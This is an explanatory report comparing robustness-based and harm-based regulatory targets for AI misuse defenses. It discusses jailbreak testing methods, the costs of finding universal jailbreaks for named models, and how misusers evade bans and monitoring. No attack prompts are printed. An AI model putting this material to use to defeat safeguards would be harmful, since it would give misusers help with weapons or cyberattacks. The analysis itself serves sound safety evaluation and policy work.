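# Which misuse defenses harm-based and robustness-based regulatory targets reward

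## The two kinds of target and the defenses a developer can choose

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, such as preparing an attack with a biological agent or breaking into a company's computers. A regulator who wants to reduce misuse can ask a model's developer how often attacks on the model's safeguards succeed, or can ask how much harm people do with the model.

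A developer can do well on one kind of target and badly on the other. Suppose one attack in five succeeds against one developer's model, but the developer sells it only to a few hundred laboratories whose staff it has vetted, and none of them has misused it. Suppose only one attack in 100 succeeds against a second developer's model, but hundreds of millions of people use it anonymously, and a handful of them get what they need for a serious crime. A regulator who counts successful attacks would rate the second developer higher, while one who counts harm would rate the first higher.

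A *robustness target* sets how well safeguards must resist deliberate attempts to get around them. A *harm target* sets how much *residual harm* is allowed, meaning the expected or actual harm from misuse that remains once all defenses are in place. The choice of target affects spending because a company has more reason to pay for defenses that count toward its target than for those that don't. No regulator has used a pure version of either target, so the evidence on their effects is indirect and comes from tests of safeguards, developers' accounts of their own defenses, and the regulation of other industries.

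### What a robustness target measures

Robustness tests look for *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get it to do what its safeguards should block. The simplest score is the *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that get a harmful answer. Testers worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, because a misuser who finds one can reuse it for further requests.

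Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the jailbreak must turn any question into a prompt that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. A regulator who wrote "no universal jailbreaks" into a rule would have to choose between these definitions.

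This report uses *prompt test* to mean a procedure like FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's testers sent each attack to the model as a user's message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and scored the text that came back. This tests the model together with any filters its developer runs around it. A tester can run a prompt test before release, repeat it later, and compare companies on the same attacks. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on such a test.

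### What a harm target measures, and its two versions

A harm target concerns events in the world, such as deaths or financial losses. It should count only the harm that results from *uplift*, which is how much the model adds to what a misuser could do without it. If a chatbot tells a criminal only what he could have learned just as quickly from a library book, the uplift is close to zero, however serious the crime.

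Such a target comes in two versions, which differ in when the regulator acts.

In the *forecast version*, the developer estimates expected harm before release and shows that it falls below a limit. Clymer and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe a hypothetical developer who argues that the expected large-scale harm from its assistant, with safeguards on, stays below some threshold. The developer measures how long skilled testers need to defeat the safeguards, then uses an "uplift model" to convert that effort into an estimate of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring how to translate safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk.

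In the *penalty version*, the regulator or a court makes the developer pay after harm happens. This requires no forecast, but someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the model. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) also treats performance standards and after-the-fact liability as separate ways to regulate generative AI.

Older industries have long experience with this distinction. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for American regulators of hazardous industries, sorts rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the problem itself. A rule that an electrical component must pass a shock-resistance test requires a result for one contributor, and a robustness target is the same kind of rule. Making oil companies liable for spills addresses the problem itself,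 as the penalty version would. Such liability can change what people do without requiring specific actions, as when maintenance staff put out wet-floor signs to keep people from slipping.

The forecast version is harder to classify because it aims at the whole problem but has the developer give the regulator an analysis. The National Academies class "safety case" regulation, in which a firm argues in a structured document that its operation is safe, among rules that require an action. A developer under the forecast version is therefore accountable for the quality of its argument, while the penalty version holds it accountable for what happened, including anything its argument missed.

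The same framework helps explain why a harm target can credit more kinds of defense. American fuel-economy rules set an average for a carmaker's whole fleet and let the company choose whether to cut weight, shrink engines or improve the shape of the body. A developer facing a limit on harm would have similar freedom. It could, for example, vet customers instead of doing another round of training if vetting prevented more harm per dollar.

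Real rules usually mix the types. The National Academies observe that regulators who require a firm to run a safety management system tend to add rules aimed at particular sources of risk. The European Union's AI Act is also mixed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes it as regulation by process and standards, under which developers of the general-purpose models with the widest risks must evaluate them, build safeguards against misuse, monitor, and report incidents. These are duties to act, and meeting them doesn't prove that a model resists misuse or causes little harm. But on the interpretation in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 15 requires a high-risk system to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to bypass its safeguards, which is in effect a robustness requirement. A Code of Practice for general-purpose models accompanies the Act.

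### The defenses, in the order a misuser meets them

Two surveys map what developers can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers biological weapons and groups defenses by function:

- limiting what the model is capable of
- shaping how it responds
- detecting misuse and intervening
- controlling access
- supporting defenses outside the AI industry

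It also sorts them by whether they act on the model, on the system around it, or on society. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research institute, also covers chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. It identifies five current practices. Filtering of training data and later training act on the model, monitoring and access control act at deployment, and evaluation before release informs the decision whether to release the model and on what terms. Unlike the Forum, GovAI counts evaluation as a safeguard and leaves out defenses in wider society.

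The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* provides the most useful way to divide defenses when asking which ones a prompt test measures. It separates safeguards that operate once an attacker has access, safeguards that keep attackers out, and safeguards that keep the others effective over time. A prompt tester starts with a working account and stops after a fixed set of attacks, so the test measures the first kind well and the other two poorly.

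**Capability withholding** means not training a dangerous capability into a model, or not releasing a model that has it. Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls interventions on training data potentially powerful, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, find filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Filtering is also hard to do well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists obstacles including cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality and the many languages of the internet. The Forum adds that in biology, the knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps people who develop vaccines.

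A prompt test does not reliably measure this defense. If the model lacks the knowledge and its answer states this, the attack fails and the score improves. If the model gives a detailed but wrong answer, the tester may still count the attack as a success, because a test like FAR.AI's does not directly assess accuracy or ultimate uplift. An unreleased model normally has no public score.

**Identity checks.** Identity checks, also called KYC ("know your customer") after the banking requirement, establish who a user is before or during access. They may deter people who would act only anonymously, and they make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. They also add friction, reduce privacy, and exclude honest people who have reasons to stay anonymous. Prompt tests measure none of these effects, because the tester already has access. Clymer and colleagues would have a separate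 team try to defeat the identity checks alone, supplemented by expert judgment about methods that would be illegal to try.

Under **tiered access**, a developer gives more dangerous capabilities only to users who have passed stricter vetting. A virologist at a known institute, for example, might get detailed answers that the public version withholds. The Forum describes a related practice, staged deployment, in which verified researchers receive a new model first and wider groups follow. It warns that monitoring becomes harder as more people get access. A prompt test shows how the model behaves for the tester's own tier, but it can't show whether the vetting has kept the wrong people out of the other tiers.

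**Refusal training.** When a misuser with an account types a request, the model itself may decline. Developers train it to do so by showing it examples of good refusals, rewarding answers that human or AI raters prefer, and training it further on attacks that fooled earlier versions. As the Forum points out, this changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. Prompt tests are better suited to this defense than to any other, because the answer shows directly whether the model refused.

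**Classifiers.** A *classifier* is a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it judges dangerous. One may check the request before the model reads it, and another may check the answer before the user receives it. Classifiers use extra computing power and add delay. They also produce *false positives*, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks, and the Forum warns that biology filters may block scientists' legitimate requests at a high rate. A prompt test measures the effect of classifiers well if the tester attacks the service customers use rather than the bare model. The attack success rate doesn't count false positives, so a system that refused every question would score perfectly. To find false positives, a tester also has to send legitimate requests.

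When the Forum compared its members' safety frameworks in July 2025, refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs were the technical safeguards that all of them included. Some also included data filtering, staged deployment and monitoring of users over time, and the Forum marked identity verification as experimental or proposed. Developers thus agreed most widely on the defenses that a prompt test measures best. No robustness target was in force to cause this, but such a target would at first reward what companies already do.

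**Account monitoring** means reviewing an account's behavior over time to warn, suspend, ban or report its user. It can catch a person whose requests look harmless individually but not when viewed over a month. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Bengio and colleagues caution that enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research and that some misuse is hard to detect.

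Prompt tests miss account bans because they score answers one at a time. Bans also interfere with testing, since testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their hypothetical testers continue, tell them when they would have been banned, and add the time a real misuser would have needed to get a new account.

Relying on monitoring can also lower a developer's robustness score. The Forum notes that a developer might monitor users instead of refusing requests, since an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to change approach and become less visible. A developer that allowed some borderline answers to see who was asking could score worse on a prompt test, even if it caught more misusers.

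**Patching** means repairing safeguards when someone finds a jailbreak, since no set of safeguards holds forever. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that pays for reports of new jailbreaks, adds them to its training data, and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. Gleave, however, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that disclosure channels are inconsistent across laboratories, and that laboratories dispute how severe outside researchers' findings are. A single prompt test cannot distinguish a company that fixes a jailbreak overnight from one that leaves it unfixed for months, so testers have to repeat the same attacks later. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment for much the same reason.

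A misuser who has extracted a harmful answer still has to act on it, and society has its own protections that can stop an attack or limit its harm. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Companies can repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, and governments can stockpile vaccines and watch for outbreaks. Evidence on how well such measures work against AI-enabled threats is sparse, according to Bengio and colleagues. In July 2025 the Forum noted that no law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and that not all of them did.

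A prompt test does not measure these protections. A forecast of harm reflects them if the forecaster includes them. Under the penalty version, they count automatically because they reduce the harm that occurs, and the developer benefits whether or not it helped pay for them.

These outside protections also matter because of *displacement*, in which misusers blocked from one model or tool move to another. The Forum expects capable models to become cheaper to train and obtain, so one company's safeguards may lose their value if another developer releases a similar model without any. DNA screening still applies whichever model the buyer used.

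## One safety budget under each target: a worked example

The defenses act at different points between a person's decision to do harm and the harm itself, so expected harm can be written as a product:

**harm = attempts × chance of getting access × chance of getting the answers × chance of success with them × damage**

"Attempts" is the number of misuse attempts people make in a year, and "damage" is the average loss from a successful one. Each chance assumes that the misuser has passed the earlier steps, which makes the multiplication exact. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a similar chain of steps toward a biological attack.

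Risk modelers usually work with fewer factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The version above splits the chance of success into three factors so that each defense has a factor it affects. Identity checks and tiered access lower the chance of getting access, and account bans revoke access. Refusal training and classifiers lower the chance of getting the answers. DNA screening lowers the chance of succeeding with the answers, and vaccine stockpiles limit the damage.

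A robustness score measures only the third factor, the chance that a misuser eventually gets everything they need. It measures this indirectly, because a misuser whose attack fails can try again.

Halving any factor halves the harm if the others stay the same, so a developer who cared only about harm would look for the cheapest factor to halve, which might not be the third. Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and found that none of their four factors was the main source of uplift. Their experts also disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities. Unlike a robustness target, a harm target would need estimates of those three quantities.

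Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to one of the most capable models of spring 2026 would add about $68 billion a year in damage from cybercrime. To bring this below $1 billion, a figure they borrow from a California law on catastrophic AI risk, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The 1.5% is not a forecast, because they chose the inputs for illustration and left out the help AI gives to defenders. They also list what an auditor would need to check such a claim. The list includes jailbreak resistance, the error rate of identity checks, evasion of monitoring, hijacked accounts, theft of the model and purchases through intermediaries.

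### Why effort follows the score

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when someone pays for only the measurable part of a job. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication and drill the basic skills in the tests instead.

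In the formal model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total attention given. Higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The effect is strongest when an essential task can't be measured. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in their model then pays a flat fee, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all effort into speed. The flat fee works because they assume people willingly do some work without extra pay.

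If the regulator rewards a low attack success rate, a developer with a fixed safety budget gets credit for spending on classifiers but not for spending on identity checks.

Whether the reward does damage depends on how the tasks affect each other's costs. In the two-task version of the model, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as this expression:

**B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂**

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the rise in the cost of further effort on one task when the worker puts more effort into the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is smaller, possibly zero. If effort on one task lowers the cost of effort on the other, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is larger.

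Defenses in a safety budget probably both compete for money and support each other. Money spent on a classifier can't go to identity checks, but a classifier can make account monitoring cheaper. In the hypothetical deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifiers log each request they block, so a developer that improved its classifiers only to raise its score would still give its monitoring staff better leads.

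The analogy has limits. Pay in the model rises with every unit of measured work, while a regulator would more likely set a pass mark. A developer that had passed could then spend the rest of its budget elsewhere. Developers also have their own reasons to stop misuse, including protecting their reputations. A robustness target would therefore be more likely to shrink the budget for unmeasured defenses than to eliminate it.

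Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a different way a target can fail. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum only for firms that adapt a general-purpose model, the model's developer may invest less in safety and leave those firms to make up the difference. They treat safety as a single number, so their result doesn't apply to shifts between defenses.

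### Penalties for acts and penalties for harm

A second body of theory concerns when the law should step in. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) follows the outline of *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) and distinguishes preventing an act, punishing the act whether or not harm follows, and punishing only when harm occurs. A fine for missing a robustness target punishes the act of offering a model with weak safeguards. The penalty version of a harm target punishes harm. The forecast version is closest to prevention, because a developer whose forecast is too high can't release the model.

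Shavell's main argument against relying on harm-based penalties is that the offender may be unable to pay. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the benefit, so the person shouldn't do it. If the law penalizes only actual harm, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 offsets a benefit of 50. If the law instead imposes a guaranteed penalty of 100 for the act, assets of 50 are enough.

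The same arithmetic applies to a large developer facing a catastrophe. In an invented case, a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to $100 billion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected bill is only $20 million. The developer would refuse to pay $50 million for a defense that removed the risk, even though the defense would prevent twice that amount in expected harm.

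The chance of escaping a penalty weakens the incentive further. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists it among four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation, along with ability to pay, administrative cost and who knows more about the risk. Harm-based penalties often work better when the regulated party knows more than the regulator, as a developer usually does about its own accounts and customers. Regulators who can't tell how dangerous an act is can use the resulting harm as evidence, and the threat of paying for that harm leads the better-informed party to take care. Harm-based penalties also save administrative effort, because most risky acts never lead to harm and so never come to court.

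Shavell also observes that safety regulators tend to require things that are easy to judge and inspect. They require a hotel to install sprinklers but don't usually regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement. An outsider can run and repeat a prompt test, much like a sprinkler inspection, but would find it harder to judge the quality of day-to-day account monitoring. Act-based regulation of AI may therefore drift toward robustness scores even if other defenses prevent more harm.

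### From testers' hours to expected harm

The *uplift model* of Clymer and colleagues puts different defenses on one scale. It measures each defense by how long it delays a misuser, then estimates how much harm that delay prevents. The model covers novices with less than $30,000 and counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

The procedure begins with a safeguard test. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to harm, and paid testers try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent on evasion. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

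Next, the developer adds the delay from bans, estimated from the separate test of identity checks described earlier. If a banned user would need a week to get a new account, each ban adds a week.

The developer then needs a *time-cost curve*, which shows how a misuser's chance of success grows with the time they spend. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the AI assistant and another for the assistant without safeguards. Safeguards shift the second curve to the right. Suppose a misuser would ask an unprotected assistant 50 questions by day 50, and safeguards would add 30 days to getting the same answers. Their chance of success on day 80 with safeguards would then equal their chance on day 50 without them.

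Delay matters only if it makes people give up. The experts therefore also estimate a *willingness-to-pay distribution*, which describes how long misusers are prepared to spend. Combining it with a time-cost curve gives the yearly risk:

**risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people try before stopping. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries.

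Uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without the assistant. The paper's equation for the risk without the assistant uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. This appears to be a slip, because the paper defines a no-assistant curve just above the equation, and the subtraction makes sense only with that curve.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this conversion as the critical link between test results and estimates of risk. Without it, a developer may know how many hours an attacker needs to evade its safeguards but not whether that is enough. Clymer and colleagues note that experts can judge extreme results without a model, such as when evasion clearly takes more time than the answers save.

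The conversion requires strong assumptions. It assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, so safeguards never discourage anyone from starting. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the assumptions are false, though a developer can choose each one to overstate the risk. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

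### The example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies Clymer and colleagues' model. A misuser has no chance of success without 50 harmful answers from a developer's AI model, and everyone who gets all 50 has the same chance. Harm is therefore proportional to the share of misusers who persist long enough to get them.

The share willing to spend at least t hours is exp(−t/100), so average patience is 100 hours and about 1% of those remaining give up each hour.

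At first, 20% of attacks succeed, so a misuser needs five attempts on average for each answer. At 12 minutes per attempt, each answer takes one hour. All 50 answers take 50 hours, and 61% of misusers persist that long. The developer bans suspicious accounts, and a misuser loses five over those 50 hours, but opening a new one takes no time.

The developer has money for one improvement, and two are available at the same price:

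- A better classifier cuts the attack success rate to 5%. Each answer now takes 20 attempts, or four hours.
- Identity checks make each banned account take 40 hours to replace. Five bans add 200 hours.

| Defense added | Attack success rate | Hours needed | Misusers who persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 50 | 61% |
| Better classifier | 5% | 200 | 14% |
| Identity checks | 20% | 250 | 8% |
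| Both | 5% | 400 | 2% |

If a regulator set a robustness target requiring an attack success rate below 10%, the developer would buy the classifier. Under a harm target requiring that fewer than 10% of misusers persist, it would buy identity checks. Of every 100 people who set out to misuse the model, about 14 would get what they needed under the robustness target and about 8 under the harm target.

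This ranking depends on the assumption that replacing a banned account takes 40 hours. If it took 30, identity checks would add 150 hours, the same as the classifier. If a misuser could buy a verified account in one hour, identity checks would add only five hours and 58% of misusers would persist, so the robustness target would lead to the better purchase. A later section covers how well real identity checks and bans work.

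The results also depend on how patient misusers are. If they were willing to spend 400 hours on average, 88% would persist with neither defense, 61% with the classifier, 54% with identity checks and 37% with both. The defenses would rank in the same order, but one improvement alone would no longer be nearly enough. A regulator who looked only at the attack success rate would see the same drop from 20% to 5% at either level of patience.

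The number of answers matters for a similar reason. People who needed only 5 answers would each spend 20 hours against the better classifier, and 82% of them would persist. They might also finish before the first ban. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

The example probably understates what the two defenses can do together. It assumes five bans in every case, even though a misuser makes about 1,000 attempts with the better classifier instead of 250. A developer who banned accounts for blocked attempts would ban that person more often, and each extra ban would add 40 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result reverses in this situation, because spending on the measured defense makes the unmeasured one more effective.

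### If one jailbreak works on everything

So far the misuser has had to work for each answer separately. Now suppose that 80 hours of work produces a universal jailbreak, after which the misuser can get all 50 answers without further work.

With the better classifier alone, a misuser needs 80 hours instead of 200, and the share of misusers who persist rises from 14% to 45%. Most of the classifier's benefit disappears, but the attack success rate might still be 5% on a standard set of attacks that doesn't include the new jailbreak.

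With both defenses, the result depends on how the developer decides whom to ban. If it detects the misuser by other means, such as payment details or outside reports, the five bans still add 200 hours. The total is then 280 hours, only 30 more than with identity checks alone, and 6% persist. Using the same classifier to flag accounts makes monitoring cheaper, but a jailbreak that fools the classifier may also prevent the bans. If it does, the misuser needs only 80 hours, and 45% persist again.

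A robustness target can reflect the 80 hours if the regulator chooses the score carefully. Timm and colleagues also report the expected amount an attacker spends on queries before finding a universal jailbreak. They rate safeguards as weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. This measure is closer than a success rate to what the uplift model needs, but it leaves out the attacker's working time and would be the same whether or not bans still worked.

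Speed of repair also matters. Suppose the developer notices and fixes each universal jailbreak after it has yielded 25 answers. The misuser must then find two, which takes 160 hours, and with the classifier alone, 20% of misusers persist instead of 45%. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats finding flaws in advance and repairing them after an attack as separate investments. In a *Stackelberg model*, one side commits first and the other responds. Here, the defender chooses its spending before the attacker decides how hard to search. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten the time a system stays compromised without making a compromise less likely, so the attack success rate would not reflect the improvement.

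Clymer and colleagues simulate a similar event, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection from a deployed assistant. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, because misusers need time to complete their projects. A developer who could respond within one month would stay below the limit, but that response would be too late if a jailbreak allowed serious harm within days.

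### If another provider's model will do

Now suppose there is no universal jailbreak, but misusers can get the same 50 answers from another provider's model in 120 hours. They choose whichever model takes less time. Since 30% of misusers are willing to spend 120 hours, at least 30% persist no matter what this developer does.

With neither improvement, misuse takes only 50 hours with this developer's model, so misusers stay with it and 61% persist. Either improvement raises the time needed above 120 hours and sends everyone who persists to the other provider. If a regulator counts only harm done with this developer's model, the share it counts falls from 61% to zero. If it counts total harm, the share falls from 61% to 30%. Adding the second improvement lowers neither figure further, and even the first is larger than necessary. If replacing a banned account took 15 hours, the total would be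 125 hours, enough to make misusers leave.

A target based on the developer's own share of harm would therefore reward the developer for sending misusers elsewhere, and credit it with about twice the reduction that society got. A target based on total harm would avoid this but would hold the developer responsible for misuse of a model it doesn't control. Anterola and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has said its safety framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. A later section covers how often misusers switch.

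Defining uplift involves the same choice, because uplift depends on what the misuser could have used instead. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in a position paper from MIT, compare an AI model with "conventional tools". Anterola and colleagues found that the companies' thresholds differ on this point. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks used a world without generative AI as its baseline. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biological weapons used the tools available in 2021, and its cyber thresholds specified no baseline.

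In the example, the developer's original model adds 61 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 31 compared with a world that contains the other provider's model. A developer's measured uplift could therefore fall because a competitor released a dangerous model, even if the developer improved none of its defenses. A fixed comparison, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents that but ignores alternatives that misusers now have.

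Neither the classifier nor identity checks can reduce the remaining 30%, however much this developer spends, but defenses that act on the last two factors can. If DNA screening halved the chance of success for everyone who had the answers, it would halve the remaining harm. Under a target for total harm, the developer's next dollar might do more good spent on screening than on its own product.

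## The case for robustness targets

The main argument for robustness targets is that an attack success rate is easier to measure than the quantities in the worked example, which used invented figures. A regulator would need real figures, including how many people try to misuse a model, how long they keep trying, and how quickly a banned user gets back in. The developer has some of this information, and nobody has the rest. But anyone with an account and a set of test requests can measure an attack success rate.

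The difference matters most when a developer has weak safeguards and wants to look safe. In the example, identity checks worked well if a banned account took 40 hours to replace, but hardly at all if it took one hour. A developer trying to pass a harm target would have an incentive to assume 40 hours, and a regulator without access to its account records would struggle to disprove it. The same developer could dispute the design of a prompt test, but changing an assumption wouldn't change which attacks had succeeded.

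A prompt test can also be run before any harm occurs, whereas a harm target that relies on penalties can be enforced only afterward. For biological weapons, the first clear evidence of harm might be an epidemic.

Testers can run the same attacks on every company's models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI complains that developers had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the one before it. Such comparisons show whether a company is improving, but not whether its model is secure or how it compares with a competitor's. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI services they buy to meet a shared standard, and use that standard to decide which models to test most closely.

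Developers can also improve robustness if they work at it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Developers therefore can't expect models to become secure just by becoming more capable, and a robustness target would reward security work they might otherwise skip.

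A standard that covered every provider would also ease the problem of displacement. In the example, 30% of misusers persisted because they could use another provider's model, which took 120 hours. If a common standard raised that time to 200 hours, and the developer's own model took at least as long, only 14% would persist. FAR.AI likewise argues that security depends on the weakest capable model within an attacker's reach.

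### FAR.AI's leaderboard and Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's tests of June and July 2026 show what such a standard might look like. Its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* covers help with cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons. Under it, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types reliably produces usable help. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with defenses that several competitors have already described publicly and deployed.

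The testers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. They tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests seek specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half are openly malicious. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests, so one that works on every technical request must also work on at least half of the openly malicious ones.

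Trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the testers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72.

Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost everything, even when the testers repeated each request ten times. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 requests at least once, and the other three models with one at most. With jailbreaks, the models differed enormously:

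| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. A skilled attacker would therefore probably pay less than the costs in the table.

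The $58 and $278 are what the testers spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

**cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried**

The imagined attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, keeps it if at least half succeed, then tests the survivors on about 100 requests and stops at the first universal one. If the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, the formula raises the number of candidates tried, since the model then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

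A regulator should be wary of setting a pass mark in dollars. If the hypothetical attacker skips the first eight-request trial and tests every candidate in full, the median cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $393 to about $3,300. That moves it from FAR.AI's "weak" band to "moderate", although nothing about the model has changed. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures, since the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the testers tried.

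The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical minimum. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000, and it calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The minimum applies only to someone drawing attacks at random from FAR.AI's collection, so an expert using other methods might spend less.

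### How far to trust the results

An AI grader decided which attacks had succeeded. Timm and colleagues compared its decisions with human judgments of 600 responses and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These errors mostly favor the developers. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal.

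The grader did worst in biology, where it missed a third of the successes. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked strongest in biology, so the grader's misses may explain some of their strong results. They probably don't explain all of them, because both services blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model generated anything.

The zeros look more reliable, because the human graders also checked 200 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, earlier models from the two companies that did best, and found no successful attacks. F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (August 2026), a monthly bulletin from a security vendor, is consistent with this. Its own ranking put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

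Repeating the test on successive models can also show a regulator which domains a developer has improved. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The developer had apparently fixed biology and neglected the other domains, which a single overall score would have hidden.

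July's results are already old, because all of these companies have since released newer models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now place Grok 4.7 High third. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, covers releases from November 2026. Gray Swan's attacks broke the biological safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra on 2.9% of attempts and those of Gemini 4 Neon on 6.2%. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. These are averages over single attempts, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, but they suggest that Google's safeguards are still weaker than OpenAI's.

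Outside testers face more obstacles than the argument from testability implies. Gleave points out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Confidentiality agreements can also stop testers from publishing what they find. A regulator who wanted independent scores would have to give testers legal protection and the right to publish.

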